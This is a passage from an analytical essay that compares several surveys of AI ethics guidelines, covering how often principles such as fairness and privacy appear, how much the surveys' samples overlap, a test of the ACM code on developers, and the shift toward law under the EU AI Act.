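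Two more documents in the sample raise the subject. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose lead drafter was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, call for continuous research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The Morning Paper's *Ethically aligned design* (2017) lists eight sections in the first version of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), including one on the safety of AGI.

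All four appear to satisfy Hagendorff's rule. The IEEE devoted a section to AGI, and the other three texts are under 800 words each, short enough for brief statements to count. AGI would then have at least four marks, as many as certification and more than whistleblower protection. He could fairly have said that most of the guidelines omit it. His explanation also fits the evidence badly, since about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the Asilomar principles.

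In late 2026, companies and governments publicly discuss how to keep control of AI that exceeds human ability, so "purely speculative" does not describe how they treat the subject either. A September 2025 statement listed by the Future of Life Institute, with more than 106,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

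The error does not invalidate the other omissions on the list, because each can be checked separately against the texts. But it shows that establishing that a topic is absent takes more checking than establishing that it is present. A single passage can disprove an absence, and the IEEE's second version alone is as long as a book.

### Testing a code of ethics on developers

Hagendorff opens his paper by asking whether guidelines have an impact on decisions in AI, and answers "No, most often not." Like AlgorithmWatch, he objects to guidelines without enforcement and suspects that companies use them to ward off laws. His main explanation for the guidelines' lack of impact is economic. Companies want to earn money from AI quickly, and engineers have neither systematic training in ethics nor the power to raise concerns. He borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle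 brake on an intercontinental aeroplane.

For evidence on individuals, Hagendorff relies on one experiment. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, serves as a basis for ethical decisions, as the ACM intends. The researchers knew of no earlier test of this.

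The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant read about a fictional company that had just hired them as lead developer. A randomly chosen half were told that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version that linked to the full text. The other half were told only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

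All participants then responded to 11 written scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. The scenarios covered issues such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and reporting a problem. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, a developer could either copy company data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 84% chose to stay, and so did 84% of those who had not. Excluding two students who apparently hadn't looked at the code did not change the result.

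Hagendorff takes this to mean that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. McNamara and colleagues point out that they measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and that a larger sample might have revealed significant effects. The second point is serious because the groups had only 29 to 56 people. In the scenario on user data, 52% of the students who had seen the code chose the second of the two actions, against 35% of the others. Among professionals, the figures were 59% and 46%. Gaps like these can easily arise by chance among 11 scenarios, but the study is too small to distinguish them from chance, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect either.

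The comparison was also narrow. Both groups had heard that their employer took ethics seriously, so the experiment tested only what the code's wording adds to that message. The ACM code covers computing in general rather than AI specifically. Participants saw it once, in a questionnaire, not in a workplace where colleagues could appeal to it or managers could enforce it. If guidelines work by changing what a company buys, audits or punishes, an experiment on individual readers would not detect that effect.

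Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, which tested business students. Their null result is therefore a good reason to doubt that giving developers a code of ethics is enough, but it is weak support for the broader claim that guidelines achieve nothing.

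Another finding suggested a different approach. A scenario about software that cheats on a test resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and 19 students mentioned the scandal afterwards. None of the 19 was willing to build the software, while some of the other students were. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research, noted that the sample was very small. The researchers also did not control which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. In an announcement by the researchers' university, NC State (2018), co-author Emerson Murphy-Hill still called maintaining a robust code of ethics admirable, but said the profession now had to ask what else would promote ethical behaviour.

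Hagendorff proposes that ethicists learn the technical details and move towards "microethics", which deals with matters such as how developers select training data. This is compatible with his complaint that guidelines favour technical fixes if the complaint is about which problems the guidelines cover and the proposal is about how to solve them. A developer applying a general principle such as justice still has to decide which data to use, and only two of the 22 documents contained any genuinely technical explanation.

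## How the four surveys agree and differ

The four surveys asked different questions, so some of their results were bound to differ.

| | AlgorithmWatch | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collect guidelines and show who can enforce them | Test whether issuers worldwide agree | Compare prominent documents side by side | Find overlaps and omissions, and ask whether guidelines work |
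| Documents | 167 | 84 | 36 | 22 |
| Selection | Own search and public submissions | Written search protocol | Purposive sampling | Database search, then narrow criteria |
| Languages | Several, including English, German and French | English, German, French, Italian, Greek | Several | English |
| Unit counted | Whole documents, by enforceability | 11 principles | 8 themes containing 47 principles | 22 issues |
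| Main finding | Very few guidelines have any sanction behind them | Five principles recur, with different meanings | Consensus is growing around eight themes | The commonest issues are those with technical fixes |

### The same subjects at different percentages

Three of the surveys counted principles. The table sets their nearest categories side by side.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Hagendorff |
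|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 73% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 82% |
| Accountability | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Safety | 71% | 81% | 73% |
| Human control | no separate category | 69% | 55% |

The surveys' categories match only roughly. For Jobin and colleagues, the accountability row shows the figure for responsibility, and the safety row shows the figure for the broader principle of non-maleficence. They put self-determination under freedom and autonomy (40%), but discussed whether humans must always answer for what AI does as part of responsibility. Hagendorff counted explainability separately, which probably lowers his figure for transparency.

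AlgorithmWatch can't supply a column, because it did not code its documents.

Every figure in the table is above one half, which supports the claim that guidelines from many issuers deal with the same subjects. The order of those subjects is much less consistent. Only fairness is in the top two every time, while privacy comes fifth for Jobin and colleagues, shares second place for Fjeld and colleagues, and shares first place for Hagendorff.

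### Sustainability and privacy under different rules

Jobin and colleagues found sustainability in 14 of 84 documents (17%) and considered it underrepresented. Hagendorff counted 16 of 22 (73%), but for a category that combines sustainability with the common good and well-being. Jobin and colleagues counted those two under beneficence, which they found in 41 documents. If they had merged sustainability and beneficence, the combined category would have appeared in at least 41 documents (49%), if every document on sustainability also mentioned beneficence, and at most 55 (65%), if none did. Merging the categories would therefore have closed more than half of the gap between the two surveys.

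Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard put environmental responsibility under accountability, so it is not a separate theme in their survey. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon quote their explanation in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*. People had often asked the Harvard team why sustainability wasn't more prominent, and they replied that they had not found enough related concepts to make up a theme.

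The difference between the surveys on privacy is harder to explain. Jobin and colleagues found privacy in 47 of 84 documents (56%), and Fjeld and colleagues found it in 35 of 36 (97%). The gap could come from how they counted, since Jobin and colleagues used a narrow category that left out consent, while Fjeld and colleagues used a theme that covered eight principles. It could also come from Fjeld and colleagues' preference for prominent documents.

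Hagendorff's figures help separate the two effects. His privacy category was also narrow, and his marking rule was stricter than that of Jobin and colleagues, yet he marked privacy in 18 of his 22 guidelines (82%). A comparison of the lists shows that all but four of the 22 are also among the 84. Even if he marked privacy in all four of the others, at least 14 of the shared documents discuss it. If Jobin and colleagues also counted privacy in these 14, which seems likely given their looser rule, then they found it in at most 33 of their other 66 documents. The well-known guidelines therefore mention privacy much more often than the rest.

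A later review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It covered 200 guidelines and avoided selecting them by prominence. It defined privacy broadly, including informed consent and data minimisation, but still found it in only 137 documents (69%). That is lower than the 97% found in a more selective sample with a narrower definition. The choice of sample therefore probably explains most of the difference between 56% and 97%, though measuring how much would require coding the same documents under both schemes.

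### Ten documents in all four collections

Hagendorff found three of the 22 guidelines he reviewed through AlgorithmWatch's inventory. Fjeld and colleagues referred readers who wanted fuller collections to the inventory and to the survey by Jobin and colleagues.

Jobin and colleagues did not start from the inventory, which went online in the month their search ended and was not one of their four link pages. AlgorithmWatch may instead have borrowed from them. About 76 of their 84 documents appear in the archived inventory, depending on how different editions are counted. This overlap is weak evidence of borrowing, because two thorough searches should find many of the same texts. However, AlgorithmWatch also repeats a misspelling from their tables, "intelligenzia" for "intelligenza", in the title of an Italian government report. Either it copied the title from them or both copied it from somewhere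 else.

A recount of the lists confirms that ten documents are in all four collections:

- the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*
- the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*
- the Asilomar principles
- the Montréal Declaration
- the first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*
- the policy principles of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association
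- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association that includes Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft
- Google's AI principles
- Microsoft's AI principles
- IBM's *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*

The ten documents that appear in all four collections make up 45% of Hagendorff's sample, 28% of the Harvard sample and 12% of Jobin and colleagues' sample. AlgorithmWatch places seven of the ten in the United States. Two more documents, the Beijing principles and the OECD's recommendation, are in every collection except Jobin and colleagues', who had stopped collecting before they came out.

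This overlap weakens the evidence for convergence. Treating the three coded surveys as separate confirmations that issuers care about fairness means counting Google's principles three times. The surveys agree partly because they include the same ten documents, most of them American. The overlap is more useful as a check on the coding. Three teams using different categories read those ten documents, and all three found fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and safety in most of the documents in their samples, so it is unlikely that any one team invented these subjects.

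### Missing regions and a disputed border with law

None of the four collections covers all three of China, Africa and Latin America. Jobin and colleagues list no issuer from any of the three. In their preprint, Corrêa and colleagues name China and Mexico among the countries in the Jobin review, but the review's tables list neither. Hagendorff includes one Chinese document and nothing from Africa or Latin America. Fjeld and colleagues include Chinese and Latin American documents but none from Africa. AlgorithmWatch lists a series of guides by South Africa's Policy Action Network and two entries under China, one of them from an institute of the United Nations University, but apparently nothing from Latin America.

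Corrêa and colleagues broke their figures down by continent, which gives some idea of whether a fuller sample would have changed the results. The five most common principles were the same in Europe and North America. Asia differed slightly. Beneficence and non-maleficence, which they counted together, came fifth there at 74%, pushing accountability down to sixth at 70%. But their sample was still lopsided, with only seven documents from Latin America and 58 from the United States against 11 from China, although China published more AI research papers in 2019.

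Their method also made regional concerns hard to detect. They began with a list of principles from earlier reviews and added a new one only if more than about ten documents mentioned it. They added labour rights, children's rights and truthfulness this way. A concern found in all seven Latin American documents and no others would have fallen below the threshold.

The surveys also differ on what counts as a guideline. AlgorithmWatch lists Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making as one of its eight binding entries, while Fjeld and colleagues excluded it as regulation. The directive is not a statute, but the government can enforce it within its own departments, so both decisions are defensible. However, the choice affects the finding that guidelines lack enforcement, because a survey that excludes documents for being binding will find few binding ones among the rest. AlgorithmWatch also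 left out laws, so its low count of binding entries shows that soft law was mostly unenforced, but not how much enforceable law on AI there was.

### Later reviews by sector and on a larger scale

Rudschies and colleagues asked why reviews kept producing different lists of core principles. They compared the three coded surveys with a framework by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, which adds "explicability" to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). Justice or fairness was the only principle that all three surveys and the framework treated as core. Rudschies and colleagues attributed the differences partly to samples and methods, but suspected that the priorities of the guidelines' issuers mattered too.

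To test this, they coded 40 English-language guidelines from 2016 to 2019: 14 from public bodies, 14 from experts and 12 from private companies or groups. Most of the supposed core principles were common in this sample too, whichever review had proposed them. The exception was autonomy, which appeared in 35% of the guidelines. Differences between issuers were larger than differences between reviews.

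| Principle | Public | Expert | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 86% | 93% | 83% |
| Explainability | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| Accountability | 79% | 86% | 58% |
| Democracy and rule of law | 71% | 43% | 8% |
| Sustainability | 57% | 36% | 17% |
| Freedom | 71% | 64% | 0% |

Freedom is the clearest example of how one group's silence can keep a principle off the list, however much the others value it. It appears in 19 of the 40 documents, just under half, so a majority rule like that of Jobin and colleagues would exclude it from the core principles. Yet it appears in none of the 12 documents from private issuers and in 19 of the other 28, or 68%. Rudschies and colleagues conclude that frequency is a poor guide to ethical importance, and that reviews looking only for common ground make the debate seem more settled than it is.

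There are only 12 private documents, though, so each one shifts the private figures by about eight percentage points. Five of the 12 endorse human rights in general, which include freedom. Companies may also leave things out simply because they write less.

In a larger test, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (2021), Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues analysed 112 documents from 25 countries. Of these, 54 came from the public sector, 26 from the private sector and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which they defined to include universities and professional bodies. They kept only the latest version of each document to avoid counting any twice. They scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if the topic was absent, 1 if it was minor and 2 if it was substantive. Two researchers coded every document separately, then resolved their differences in more than 40 hours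 of discussion.

The five highest-scoring topics were social responsibility, transparency, bias and fairness, privacy, and safety and reliability, and Schiff and colleagues found that all three sectors regarded them as important. This is better evidence than another overall percentage, because it shows that the agreement doesn't come from one type of issuer outnumbering the others. The evidence isn't fully independent, since Schiff and colleagues used Jobin and colleagues' list to check for missing documents. They also noticed government documents that cited principles from NGOs, so different texts can share a source.

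Beyond those five topics, the sectors diverged. Public documents covered 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGO documents 15.5 and private ones 12. Governments paid more attention to unemployment and economic growth, and NGOs to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Companies tended to favour topics where they could offer technical fixes. This fits Hagendorff's argument, but suggests that the argument describes companies better than guidelines in general. More than half of the public documents discussed in detail how some law applied to AI, compared with about one in five private ones.

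Private documents covered fewer topics partly because they were shorter, averaging 14 pages compared with 39 for public documents and 46 for NGO ones. When Schiff and colleagues looked only at the topics each document raised, the depth of discussion was similar in all three sectors.

Corrêa and colleagues drew on the largest sample, with documents from 37 countries. They classed 98% of the documents as soft law and found that 4.5% proposed legally binding rules (a document could fall into both categories). Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Unlike the three coded surveys from 2019 and 2020, they published their dataset, so others can check the coding.

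However, one of their two main sources was AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which included about 76 documents from the review by Jobin and colleagues. If they kept all of those, well over a third of their sample was also in that review. The two reviews' top five principles are therefore similar partly because the two teams coded some of the same documents.

Newer work has mostly moved from counting principles to examining how they are used. According to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, Franzke examined 70 guidelines in 2022 and found that they largely ignored how to apply ethical principles to the use of technology. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares the approaches of the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE. It describes substantial convergence on transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, based on earlier comparisons rather than a new count.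 It also finds different priorities. The EU emphasises human agency, privacy and non-discrimination, the United States emphasises innovation, market leadership and national security, and China emphasises economic progress together with social stability.

### From guidelines to law

Rudschies and colleagues observed that private issuers favoured principles already covered by legislation, such as privacy, non-discrimination and safety. A company that promises to respect privacy may therefore only be promising to obey the law.

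Other demands have since become law, mainly through the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act prohibits certain AI practices and imposes obligations on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission issued guidelines on both in 2025, which *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists among its sources. Unlike the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, the 2025 guidelines explain how to comply with a statute.

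Many governments still rely on guidance as well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes India's AI governance guidelines (November 2025), South Korean guidelines for the financial sector (January 2026), and a Japanese guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI (June 2026).

Lawmakers who turn a principle into law have to choose among its meanings, which the guidelines had mostly left open. On transparency, issuers had asked for everything from source code to audits. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system and to mark synthetic content. The British robotics principles asked for a similar kind of transparency in 2011. Article 50 does not itself require anyone to publish code or explain a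 decision. On fairness, the Act regulates data rather than outcomes, so it takes up the demand for better datasets that Jobin and colleagues had found in many guidelines. A developer can meet such a requirement and still produce a system whose results differ between groups.
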